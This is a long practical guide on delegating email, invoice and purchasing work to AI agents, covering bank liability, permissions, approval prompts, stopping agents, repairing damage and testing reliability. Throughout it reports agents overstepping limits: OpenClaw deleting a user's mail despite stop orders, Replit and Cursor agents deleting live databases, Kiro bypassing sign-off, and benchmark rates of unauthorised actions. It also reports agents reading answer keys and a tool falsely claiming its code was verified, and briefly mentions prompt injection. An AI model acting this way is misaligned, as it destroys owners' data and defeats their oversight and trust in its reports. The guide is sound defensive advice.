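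Bank accounts are riskier. Since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's agreement has treated an agent's instructions as "authorized directly by you, without further verification" (quoted in Faisal, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, 2026). Citibank holds customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent (송, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, 2026). Other banks are rewriting their terms to keep agents out altogether (Barmann, *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*, 2026). These terms may change, because California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

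Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The Act doesn't settle whether an AI agent's action is attributable to that person if the agent ignored its instructions. Chargeflow found no government that had passed a law on who is liable when an AI agent buys on its own. In November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, not yet law, that would let consumers choose whether to confirm every contract their agent makes, only those that meet set limits, or none. A US Senate bill, also not yet law, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of their actions.

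If an agent buys the wrong thing, the owner should contact the seller first, the standard advice in *How can I get a refund on a product or service* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. NerdWallet's *Ordered by Mistake?* warns that the seller may be the only source of help when the buyer made the mistake. For a bank dispute, Kiplinger recommends acting quickly, putting the dispute in writing, revoking the agent's access and taking screenshots of the transactions. Because a refund is uncertain, the owner should normally use the full price as *L*.

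An owner can dispute a card charge or return a purchase, but can't make a recipient forget an email or recover a deleted file without a copy. Vogel notes that companies in California can't avoid civil liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. That could help an owner make a claim against the maker of an agent that misbehaved, though it might also prevent the freelancer from blaming the agent when a client is harmed.

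### Sorting the actions

The rule and its exceptions lead to three ways of handling a task. The owner checks every item when the expected saving outweighs the effort of checking, and checks a sample when a single error does little harm and can be reversed. The owner doesn't delegate a task when they couldn't absorb or undo the loss, or when a proper check would take as long as the work. The agent may still prepare the action in these cases, but the owner carries it out.

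| Treatment | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check all | Enter an invoice | A $1 check avoids an average loss of $3.60 |
| Check all | Draft a reply | A 50-cent check avoids an average loss of $1.80, if it comes before sending |
| Check all | Archive a message from a current client | The loss could easily exceed $14 |
| Check all | Buy an item at a stated price | A refund is uncertain, so the check has to come before payment |
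| Sample | Archive other messages | A 25-cent check avoids an average loss of only 9 cents |
| Sample | Label or sort newsletters | Errors cost little and are easy to undo |
| Do not delegate | Move money from a bank account | The loss may be large, and the bank may treat the transfer as the owner's own |
| Do not delegate | Send a client's confidential information | Nobody can recall it, and the client bears the harm |
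| Do not delegate | Permanently delete mail or files | The loss may be impossible to repair |
| Do not delegate | Write a summary that must be complete | Checking it means reading all the sources |

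## Limiting what an agent can do, and being able to stop it and undo its work

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she tried it on her real inbox, the agent began deleting mail.

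Willison (2026) quotes Yue's post about the incident and describes her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one labelled "Nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February unless it was on a keep list. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and ended its processes there. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of messages.

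Yue says the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens an agent's working history into a summary, and that her instruction was lost in the process. That is plausible, but it is her own account, and she was unsure about part of it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something.

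The agent's answer doesn't show whether Yue's original instruction had survived. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she asked the agent whether it remembered that it was to do nothing without her approval, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question repeated the instruction, so the model could have written this reply either way.

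Seven months earlier, a coding agent from Replit had deleted a company founder's live business database. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's report that it did so "without permission during an active code and action freeze". *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at more than 1,200 records. Both agents were able to do what their owners had told them not to do.

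### Rules and enforced limits

A rule written in the model's instructions often works, but the model may misread it, give more weight to something else or lose it partway through a task. An enforced limit is set in the account or in the software that carries out the model's tool calls. If the freelancer's mail connection doesn't include permission to delete, the mail service will refuse any delete request, whatever led the model to make it.

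According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, rules in the prompt are "soft guidance", and hard enforcement comes from tool restrictions, approvals, lists of permitted contacts and sandboxing, which confines the agent to a closed-off part of the computer. But by default, OpenClaw runs commands on its owner's machine without asking, and sandboxing is off. The developers let it run commands without asking for the sake of convenience, assuming that a personal assistant has one trusted user. Someone who installs OpenClaw and writes careful instructions may therefore have no enforced limit on what it does with their files.

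A stop command can be handled by the model or by the software that runs it. A model may treat "please stop now" as just another message. OpenClaw's own software recognises certain phrases and ends the run. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told Yue a plain "stop" was one of them. Soon after her post, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", which cover two of the three orders she had typed. The phrase must be the whole message, so her third order, "Stop don't do anything", probably still wouldn't work.

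A limit may fail because the agent has another way to do the same thing. An owner may block OpenClaw's file-editing tools but leave it the command line, which can also edit files. OpenClaw's built-in security audit checks for this combination. The freelancer might remove the mail connection's permission to send but leave the agent's browser logged in to the same mailbox, where it can still send mail. A limit is also ineffective if the agent can override it. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, found that one of three models bypassed a file's read-only setting in 13 of 100 runs, despite a written rule against doing so.

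### How often agents overstep

AuthorizationBench tests whether agents stay within what their users have authorised. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and developed them into 286 tasks, in settings such as office work, travel and finance. For each task, they specified in advance what would count as finishing it and which actions the user hadn't authorised. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum but not post there. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused any proposal that went beyond what the user had authorised.

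The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent programs. That made 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations.

Configurations that completed more tasks were no better at staying within bounds. Among the runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised action, almost the same as the overall rate. Extra reasoning made no overall difference either, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. An owner therefore can't assume that an agent did only what they asked because it completed the task well.

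Zhang and colleagues built every task around a pressure to overstep and deliberately left the unauthorised action possible. Their conclusion that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep on one therefore doesn't follow for everyday use. But more than half of the tasks used ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or an approved procedure that takes longer than a shortcut. Another is a collection of material so large that the agent loses an early restriction, which is close to what Yue thinks happened. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

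So the 19.2% rate applies to situations that tempt an agent, and the freelancer's mail may contain few or many of those. The rate for a persistent agent could also differ because the researchers capped each run at five minutes and didn't test OpenClaw.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The gap remained after adjusting for model, program, reasoning effort and subject area. Asking may not be the cause, since agents may ask more often on tasks where the boundary is easier to see. Some agents that asked still overstepped even though the simulated user was always available and knew exactly what to refuse, perhaps because an agent can ask about one step and overstep on another.

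Qu and colleagues tested coding agents on 500 harmless requests, in about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of the login details for a live system. Three of the four agents shown in the paper's example deleted the login details. The researchers deliberately built traps like this into the scenarios, so these failure rates, too, are higher than an owner should expect from ordinary work.

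How often a model overstepped depended heavily on the program running it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 27.7% in Claude Code, which the researchers ran with its permission checks off. Across the models tested in both, OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and Claude Code 69.9%, so there was no sign that asking reduced the work done. But the two programs differ in other ways, and the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out, which may make its results look better than they were.

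The study also supports writing rules down. It used 76 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they included a passage stating what the agent could touch. Without the passage, one model's rate of overstepping rose from 0.0% to 17.1%, and two other models' rates rose by 12 and 17 percentage points. When the researchers varied other features of the scenarios at the same time, the effect for the first model shrank to 2.6 points. The freelancer should therefore tell the agent exactly which spreadsheet to change and which kinds of message to archive. That takes a minute and may help a lot, but it can't be relied on to protect anything whose loss would be serious.

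### Limiting what the agent can reach

The most basic limit is to give the agent its own account, so that it doesn't inherit all of its owner's access. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in which Amazon assigned its coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems, and took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An account with only the access needed to fix the bug might have prevented this.

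The freelancer could give the agent its own mailbox, forward invoices there and share a single spreadsheet with the agent. The spreadsheet's history would show which changes the agent had made, and the freelancer could cut off its access without locking themselves out. But the agent would miss any invoice that the forwarding rule missed, and it couldn't draft replies to messages it never received. The agent needs the main inbox to do the full task, so the freelancer has to limit what it can do there.

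An agent with read-only access can look at everything in an account without being able to change it. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which don't require permission to delete. If her agent could only have read the inbox, losing the instruction would not have harmed her mail.

Read-only access would remove much of the agent's benefit for the freelancer, who would have to archive 840 messages a month by hand. At 15 seconds each, that would take three and a half hours. Permission to move messages but not delete them is a better fit, where the mail service offers it.

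Read-only access also does little to protect confidentiality. An agent that can read a client's mail and open web pages may be able to send the mail's contents to someone else, and an incoming email can contain text written to make it do so, which security researchers call prompt injection. OpenClaw suggests having a separate reader agent, with no other tools, summarise untrusted material for the main agent. This reduces the damage a malicious message can do, but the summary may leave out a detail the main agent needs, such as an invoice number.

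### Limiting what takes effect

Letting an agent draft messages but not send them keeps its mistakes from reaching other people. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, used OpenClaw to prepare a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts. If it had only been able to write drafts, Boyd could have deleted the messages before anyone received them.

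Some mail services grant drafting and sending as one permission. The freelancer can check whether theirs does by telling the agent to send a test message to the freelancer's own address and seeing whether the service blocks it. A draft-only setup delays replies. About 100 a month wait for the freelancer to read and send them, and none go out on days when the freelancer is away.

A spending cap limits how much money an agent can lose, though the agent can still buy the wrong thing. The owner can give the agent a prepaid card, or a card number with its own limit. The cap should apply to total spending as well as to each purchase, because a limit of $50 per purchase still allows 20 bad purchases of $50. An owner who pays for the model by usage should cap that spending too, in case the agent runs for hours without making progress.

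Caps can limit the number of actions as well as spending, if the product or workflow allows it. The freelancer's agent archives about 42 messages on an average day, so a daily limit of 80 would rarely interfere and would stop a mass clear-out early. Any cap sometimes blocks legitimate work, such as a backlog after a holiday or a fare that has gone up by $10. It may also stop a job halfway, leaving the owner to work out what was done.

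A dry run shows what the agent would do without letting its actions take effect. Yue had effectively asked for one, but nothing prevented the agent from acting. The owner can enforce a dry run by removing the agent's permission to make changes or by giving it a copy of the data to work on. The freelancer could give the agent read-only access to the inbox for a week and have it list, in a separate document, where it would put each message.

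A dry run delays the work, and the real run may differ from it. New mail may arrive before the real run, and the model may choose differently even if the inbox hasn't changed. It is safer for ordinary software to carry out the list of actions exactly as the owner approved it, without having the model decide again. Even then, a dry run can't show how the outside world will respond, such as whether a supplier's website will accept a form.

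### Approval prompts

With an approval prompt, the agent pauses and asks its owner to allow a particular action. If the prompt is enforced, the software holds the model's tool call, shows it to the owner and runs it only if the owner approves. If the owner just instructs the model to "ask me first", the model decides whether to ask. The model also made that decision in AuthorizationBench, so the 14.0% figure doesn't show how well enforced prompts work.

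Owners should reserve approval prompts for actions they can't undo, such as sending, paying, permanently deleting or sharing a file with someone new. The freelancer's agent doesn't need to do any of these in its normal work, so a prompt would be rare and would suggest that something had gone wrong. If the agent had to ask before archiving each message, the freelancer would get about 42 prompts a day and might stop reading them.

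An approval prompt also has to show what the owner is agreeing to. "Allow the agent to use email?" doesn't show the recipient, the text or the attachment. Even a detailed prompt may be incomplete. OpenClaw's February release fixed a fault that could make the approval text misleading and hide part of the command that would run.

The main drawback is delay. The agent starts at eight, and if the freelancer doesn't see the prompt until noon, the action and anything that depends on it wait until then. When nobody answers, the software should skip the action and list it as unfinished, because treating silence as consent would remove the protection when the owner isn't watching.

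### Stopping the agent

A reliable way to stop an agent works whether or not the model reads or obeys a message. The owner should find one before giving the agent access to anything important, and test it during a harmless run.

Stopping an agent that runs on the owner's own computer means ending its program. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* guide was written for suspected break-ins but is just as useful here. Its first step is to quit the Mac app, if that app supervises the Gateway, or to end the Gateway process itself. Closing only the chat window leaves the Gateway running in the background. An owner who doesn't know how to end a process can shut down the computer, though this may damage a file that the agent is writing.

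An agent that runs in the maker's cloud won't stop when its owner closes the app or turns off the phone. The owner has to use the product's stop control and, if that doesn't work immediately, block the agent through the accounts it uses.

The next step is to revoke the agent's access, or the first step if the owner can't reach the computer. Many mail and file services have a settings page listing connected apps, where the owner can remove the agent, often from a phone. The agent's browser may have its own logins, so the owner should also sign out all other sessions and change any passwords or access keys the agent had. If the agent had a payment card, the owner should freeze the card. It's worth both ending the program and revoking access, because a service may take a while to cut off a connection that is already open.

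The agent should stay off until the owner has removed or paused its scheduled jobs. Otherwise, restarting the computer to look for the problem may also restart those jobs, and the agent will resume the work that caused the damage when the next one is due.

### Finding and repairing the damage

Before repairing anything, the owner needs a list of everything the agent did. The best sources are the records kept by the services it acted on. In the freelancer's case, these are the mail account's sent, archive and trash folders, its filters and forwarding rules, the spreadsheet's version history, and the list of people who can open each shared file. A card statement would show any purchases.

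The agent's trace can show where to look. OpenClaw saves transcripts of its sessions, and the owner should copy them before cleaning up or reinstalling anything. Asking the agent what it did is no substitute for reading the transcripts, because its answer may leave something out.

The list should begin at the last point when the owner knows things were right, which may be well before the first visible mistake. Suppose the freelancer notices on Tuesday that the agent has archived 200 messages instead of the usual 42. The freelancer might then check the sent folder and find three replies that the agent should only have drafted, one of them from the previous Thursday. Someone who looked only at Tuesday's archive would restore the messages but miss the replies.

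Some damage gets worse with time, so the order of repair matters. Restoring archived newsletters can wait, but a supplier may still be able to cancel an order that hasn't shipped, and a client who has just received a wrong price may be about to act on it.

Restoring data can cause new losses. If the freelancer returns the whole spreadsheet to Monday's version, any correct rows from Tuesday disappear. They should save a copy of the current spreadsheet first, then restore only the damaged rows. With mail, it makes sense to restore one message and check that it is back in the right folder before moving the other 199.

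The owner then has to tell the people affected, without waiting until everything is fixed, because they can't limit the harm until they know about it. A client who received a reply in error needs to know which message to disregard and what the right answer is. If the agent sent one client's information to another, both should hear about it promptly, and the law may also require a report if personal data is involved.

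Finally, something has to change before the agent runs again. Yue's agent apologised, wrote "It won't happen again" and said it had saved a hard rule in its memory to get approval before acting. According to Tom's Hardware, text in this memory file survives compaction, so the rule was less likely to be lost than the original chat message. But the model could still break the rule. Removing the agent's permission to delete would have blocked deletions whether or not the model followed the rule.

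### What backups and version history don't recover

Backups and version history can recover data, but an agent's mistakes often have effects outside the data. In the freelancer's case, some typical errors would have these results:

| What the agent did | What the freelancer can recover | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Archived a client's question | The message | The week the client waited, and perhaps the job |
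| Overwrote rows in the spreadsheet | The old rows, from version history | A payment already made using the wrong amount |
| Moved mail to the trash | The messages, until the service empties the trash | Anything not restored by then |
| Permanently deleted a file | The most recent backup, if there is one | All changes since that backup |
| Sent one client's figures to another | A copy of what it sent | The first client's confidentiality |
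| Ordered the wrong item | The money, if the seller or card company agrees | Return costs and time |

A backup doesn't help if the agent can delete it too. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which a coding agent running in the Cursor program erased the live database of the company PocketOS, along with the backup, which was on the same storage volume. The freelancer would have the same problem if the agent could write to both the working folder and the backup folder. At least one copy should be somewhere the agent has no login for, such as a drive that the freelancer connects once a week and then unplugs.

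Synchronised folders don't protect files from an agent's deletions by themselves. When an agent deletes a file on one computer, the service usually deletes it on the owner's other devices too, often within seconds. The service may keep deleted files for a while, but in the same account, where an agent with full access might be able to delete them permanently.

Deleted items and old versions may also expire before anyone misses them. Many services keep deleted items for only about 30 days, less than half the median time that the incidents in Manifold's record stayed hidden. A message the agent trashed in March may be gone by the time a client asks about it in May. Monthly copies kept for a year would preserve such messages, except those that arrived and disappeared between two copies.

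Version history also works on one file at a time. Suppose the agent enters an invoice, archives the message and drafts a confirmation to the supplier. Restoring the spreadsheet removes the row but leaves the message in the archive and the draft in the mailbox, and the next run may treat the invoice as already entered because its message is archived. The freelancer has to use the list of effects to make all three consistent again.

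Backups can fail silently, as Wu's did, so the only way to know that one works is to restore something from it. Restoring one old invoice takes a few minutes, and it's better to do this before the agent gets permission to change anything.

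## Testing an automation before relying on it

Once limits are in place, an owner can test the automation on inputs whose correct results they already know. People who build their own tools rarely do this. Much of the evidence comes from spreadsheets, which office workers built for themselves decades before they could build agents.

### How people test what they build

Professional developers write only a minority of programs, as Ko, Abraham and colleagues point out in *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*. The rest come from people with other jobs, such as a teacher who makes a spreadsheet to save time on grading.

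*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) combined seven audits covering 367 spreadsheets that organisations were using. The auditors found errors in 24% of them, but most of the older audits used methods that would miss most errors. Among the 54 spreadsheets audited in 1997 or later, auditors found errors in 91%. Several audits counted only serious errors, such as a result that was off by at least 5%.

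Auditors can't always know the right answer, so researchers also ran experiments. About 1,000 people built 1,170 spreadsheets from written problems with known solutions. Most of the spreadsheets had only 25 to 50 cells, and 51% contained an error. In one comparison, MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience did not outperform undergraduates by a statistically significant margin.

In another experiment, researchers asked students how likely they were to have made an error. The median answer was 10%, but 86% had made one. When the researchers asked those who thought they were in the successful 14% to raise their hands, well over half the class did.

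Programmers spend 25% to 40% of their development time on testing, according to *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), while testing is extremely rare among people who build spreadsheets in industry. Many just look over the results to see if they seem reasonable, which Panko says is popular but does little. Overconfidence may be one reason people don't test. Someone who finds a few errors by looking over the results concludes that they are good at finding them, and someone who finds none concludes that there are none.

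A warning doesn't help much either. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) reports an experiment that tried to reduce overconfidence and errors, with modest success. The method was to tell one group what percentage of students had made errors on the same task (Panko, *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*).

The 91% doesn't measure how many spreadsheets badly misled their owners. For *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), auditors examined 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and discussed each suspected error with the spreadsheet's creator. Some people's work had essentially no errors. Many of the errors found had little or no effect on the results, and devastating ones were rare.

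### Non-programmers who build with AI

Recent studies of vibe coding, in which people describe a program to an AI model and use the code with little review, found similar habits. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) reviewed 101 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources. Of the 132 accounts of how people checked the code, 36% described skipping tests, 29% testing or editing by hand, 18% simply trusting the code, and 10% leaving the checks to the AI tool that wrote it. These are shares of accounts, not of people. The review also excluded experienced developers who had reviewed their code carefully, so skipping tests is probably less common among all people who code with AI.

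For *From Prompting to Verification*, the same team (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) then surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals. All three groups had similar opinions of AI-written code and recognised that it could be fragile. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on a fault because they couldn't understand the code. Differences between the groups were no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how much people coded and how long they had used AI tools. People who did more coding without AI checked more often, so practice may matter more than job title. These findings are all based on self-reports.

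An owner can compare a spreadsheet row with an invoice without reading code, but knowing the subject isn't always enough to catch mistakes. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales professionals judged AI-written analyses of marketing data, with explanations in plain language. The researchers repeatedly told them that the AI often made mistakes and asked them to find some, but the participants still often missed critical flaws, many of which required no technical knowledge to spot. The participants had to decide whether finished work looked right, which is harder than comparing it with an answer worked out beforehand.

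Two case studies suggest that persistent testing can succeed. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes how a non-developer and a developer tested and corrected an app of medium complexity, with the non-developer doing about 80% of the work. Google's tool reported that its code was verified at every round, while it was still making errors. In *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), a non-programmer wrote a specification for an app to manage school trips, had the tool build it, then tested it and corrected the faults. Both accounts come from people who succeeded, so they can't show how often others do.

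### Building a test set

A test set is a fixed collection of real or realistic inputs, with the right results written down beforehand. The freelancer can start with last month's mail. They entered its 60 invoices by hand, so most of the right results already exist, but they should check each row against its invoice for typing errors.

An ordinary month may not include the inputs most likely to cause trouble. The freelancer can look for those in older mail or make them up:

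| Test case | Right result |
|---|---|
| One message with two invoices | Two rows |
| An invoice in euros | The amount in euros, marked as euros |
| A reminder about an invoice already in the spreadsheet | No new row |
| An amount in the body of the message, with no attachment | One row |
| A client's question among newsletters | The question still in the inbox, with a draft reply |
| A day with no mail | No changes, and a report of no new mail |
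| An inbox with 2,000 messages | Every invoice entered, and nothing deleted |
| A mailbox whose login has expired | A report of the failed login |

The tests include a very large inbox because Summer Yue's small test inbox didn't reveal the problem she later ran into. The expired login tests whether the agent can tell an empty inbox from one it couldn't open.

The answer sheet should also cover what mustn't change. For example, the sent folder should be empty after every test. If the freelancer writes down only the expected rows, an agent that enters every invoice correctly but then emails all the suppliers will still pass.

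Writing the answers first also exposes decisions the freelancer hasn't made, such as whether the agent should convert euros to dollars and which day's rate it should use. Without those decisions, the agent can only guess. Once the freelancer decides, the rule belongs in the agent's instructions as well as on the answer sheet.

### Who writes the answers

Having the agent write the expected results too takes only minutes for 60 invoices, but the test can then miss the agent's errors. If the agent mistakes the pre-tax amount for the total, it will probably put the same wrong figure in the expected results, and the test will pass. A model that writes a script and then the tests for it can repeat a misunderstanding in the same way.

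An agent can help by suggesting test cases. *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019) describes AutoTest, a tool that generates test cases for a formula the user picks, because people may be unable to invent enough of them by hand. The user marks each output as right or wrong, or skips it if they can't tell. Similarly, the freelancer could ask a model for 20 ways an invoice might be unusual, then work out the right result for each one.

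The agent also mustn't be able to read the answers. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes this problem in the researchers' own tests. The agent had access to a folder containing the right answers, and in many cases it went straight to a website that hosted a copy of them. The freelancer's spreadsheet already contains last month's rows, which include the answers. The agent should work on a copy without those rows, and without access to any notes about those invoices from earlier runs.

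Even professional answer sheets can contain mistakes. An outside review found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a well-known test of AI customer service agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), and the agents' measured accuracy rose significantly. When the agent and the answer sheet disagree, the freelancer should check the invoice before assuming either is wrong.

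### Running the tests

The agent should run on copies of the mailbox and spreadsheet, without the ability to send anything. Like a dry run, this keeps mistakes from doing harm, but the freelancer also has the right answers to check the results against. They can put the expected and actual rows side by side and use a formula to highlight differences. Panko recommends a similar method for typed data, in which someone enters everything twice and the spreadsheet marks mismatched cells.

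One run isn't enough, because an agent may handle the same message correctly today and incorrectly tomorrow. If it gets a particular invoice wrong a third of the time, one run has a 33% chance of exposing the fault, while five runs have an 87% chance. Each run should start from fresh copies of the same data, or the invoices may already be entered when the second run begins.

The right fix depends on how consistently the agent fails. An agent that always enters reminders as new invoices probably needs a clearer instruction. If it makes this mistake only occasionally, the instruction may already be clear enough, and the freelancer should rely on a regular check or an enforced limit instead.

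After any correction, the freelancer should rerun the whole set, including the cases that passed before, because an instruction to ignore reminders, for example, might also make the agent skip a genuine second invoice from the same supplier. After several rounds, the instructions may fit these messages better than new ones, so it's worth holding back another month's mail and using it only for a final test once the corrections are finished.

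Preparing the answers for a month of invoices takes about an hour, or $60 at the freelancer's rate. The freelancer can reuse the answers after every change to the instructions, the model or the connected apps, and add any real message that the agent gets wrong. At the $200 per error assumed earlier, one misreading that affected ten invoices from the same supplier would cost $2,000, so the test pays for itself if it prevents that once.

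### What a clean test shows

Suppose the agent gets all *n* invoices in the final test right. If its true error rate is *p*, and each invoice is an independent chance to fail, the probability of a clean test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that probability to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. That gives a simple approximation:

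*p ≈ 3/n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. The exact equation gives these figures:

| Invoices, all correct | Upper bound on error rate | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 7 working days |
| 60 | 4.9% | 1 month |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5 months |
| 538 | 0.56% | 9 months |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | Just over 4 years |

After 60 clean invoices, the agent's error rate could still be nearly 5%. If the rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 tests of 60 invoices would come out clean. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 5%, because that probability also depends on what the freelancer knew about the agent beforehand.

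The fourth row shows the error rate at which checking every invoice breaks even for the freelancer. The freelancer would need 538 invoices without an error to rule out a higher rate, so one good month isn't enough to justify dropping the one-minute check.

A test of 60 invoices is much better at exposing a bad automation. An agent that gets 10% of invoices wrong has a 99.8% chance of making at least one mistake in the test. However, an agent with the 2% error rate assumed earlier has a 30% chance of making none.

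If the agent gets one of the 60 invoices wrong, the upper bound on its error rate rises to about 7.7%. If the freelancer then corrects the instruction, they need to test it on new invoices before claiming the smaller upper bound for zero errors, because the correction was written to fix one of the original 60. The bound also applies only to invoices like those in the test, so the freelancer should count the awkward cases separately. Those cases help find faults, but including them would make the error rate look higher than it is in an ordinary month.

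### The chance of a month without mistakes

Even an agent that gets everything right on 98% of days will make an error in about one month in three, if the days are independent. Its chance of completing 20 working days without an error is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. Over a year of 240 working days, that chance falls to less than 1%. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) applies the same arithmetic to spreadsheets, where even a low error rate per formula makes at least one error likely in a large file.

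For a 95% chance of a month without errors, the agent would have to get 99.74% of days right. By the same method as before, you would need 1,168 error-free test days to demonstrate that, or nearly five working years.

Tests of agents show a similar gap when they count only the tasks an agent completes on every attempt. In Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, GPT-5.5 came first among 18 models but completed only 52% of office-type tasks in all five attempts. Toloka sells testing services and designed this benchmark itself, so the figure is best taken as an illustration.

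### When the cases are not independent

All these calculations assume that one success or failure doesn't affect the chance of the next, which is often untrue for invoices. Suppose the 60 invoices come from six suppliers, with ten in the same layout from each, and the agent either reads a layout correctly every time or misreads it every time. The freelancer then has six independent cases instead of 60, and the upper bound on the share of layouts the agent misreads is 39%. Testing a few invoices from each of many suppliers would be better.

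Running 12 invoices five times each produces 60 results, but it still tests the agent on only 12 independent invoices. The repeat runs measure how consistently it handles each one.

Failures can also cluster. Suppose all of the agent's failures come from expired logins, each of which stops it for five working days before anyone notices. The agent still fails on 2% of days, but about 91% of months are clean, compared with 67% when failures are independent. In a bad month, however, the agent can lose a whole week of invoices.

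A persistent agent's notes from one day also affect its work on later days. If it wrongly records on Monday that a supplier's invoices are duplicates, it may skip that supplier for the rest of the week. Tests that reset the agent's memory each time would miss this. The freelancer should also run several days of old mail in order, keeping the notes from one day to the next, and treat the sequence as one case.

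### Reliability and average accuracy

Two agents can both complete 60% of their tasks, but one might always fail at the same 40% while the other might fail at any task. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an owner can plan around the first agent, for example by doing those tasks by hand, but not around the second.

Their paper first appeared in February 2026 with results for 14 models, and the final version covers 15. It takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measures them separately from average accuracy. The agents worked on the 26 remaining airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA's 165 general tasks, which involve web browsing and files. The ranges below come from the 25 November 2026 copy of the Princeton tracker, where 1 is a perfect score.

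| Dimension | How the researchers measured it | Scores of the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the outcomes, the steps and the resources used | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was, then compared that with whether it had succeeded | 0.43 to 0.84 |
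| Safety | Had a model look for broken rules, such as a wrong refund, and rate how serious they were | 0.77 to 1.00 |

The overall score is the average of the first three. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

The outcome consistency score for a task is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded, doubled, minus 1, then squared. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so a high score means only that the agent's results are repeatable. The agents' overall scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would get 0.87 if it had the same outcome every time on four fifths of the tasks and one run in five that differed on each of the others.

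Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months of model releases in the study. The agents' accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, but their overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranked third for reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more.

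Agents handled tool failures well, but rewording the instructions without changing their meaning cut accuracy by 4% to 24% of its original level. This matters less for a scheduled job, which gets the same wording every day, than for requests typed into a chat. But the freelancer should still rerun the test set after editing the instructions, even if only to tidy a sentence.

The agents' confidence was a poor guide to which tasks they had got right. A measure called discrimination gives the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing at random would score 0.5, and the best agent scored 0.75. Nine of the 15 agents had a predictability score below 0.75, the score they would have got by rating every answer 50% likely to be right. Asking an agent to flag doubtful invoices may catch some errors, but the freelancer can't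 assume that the unflagged ones are correct.

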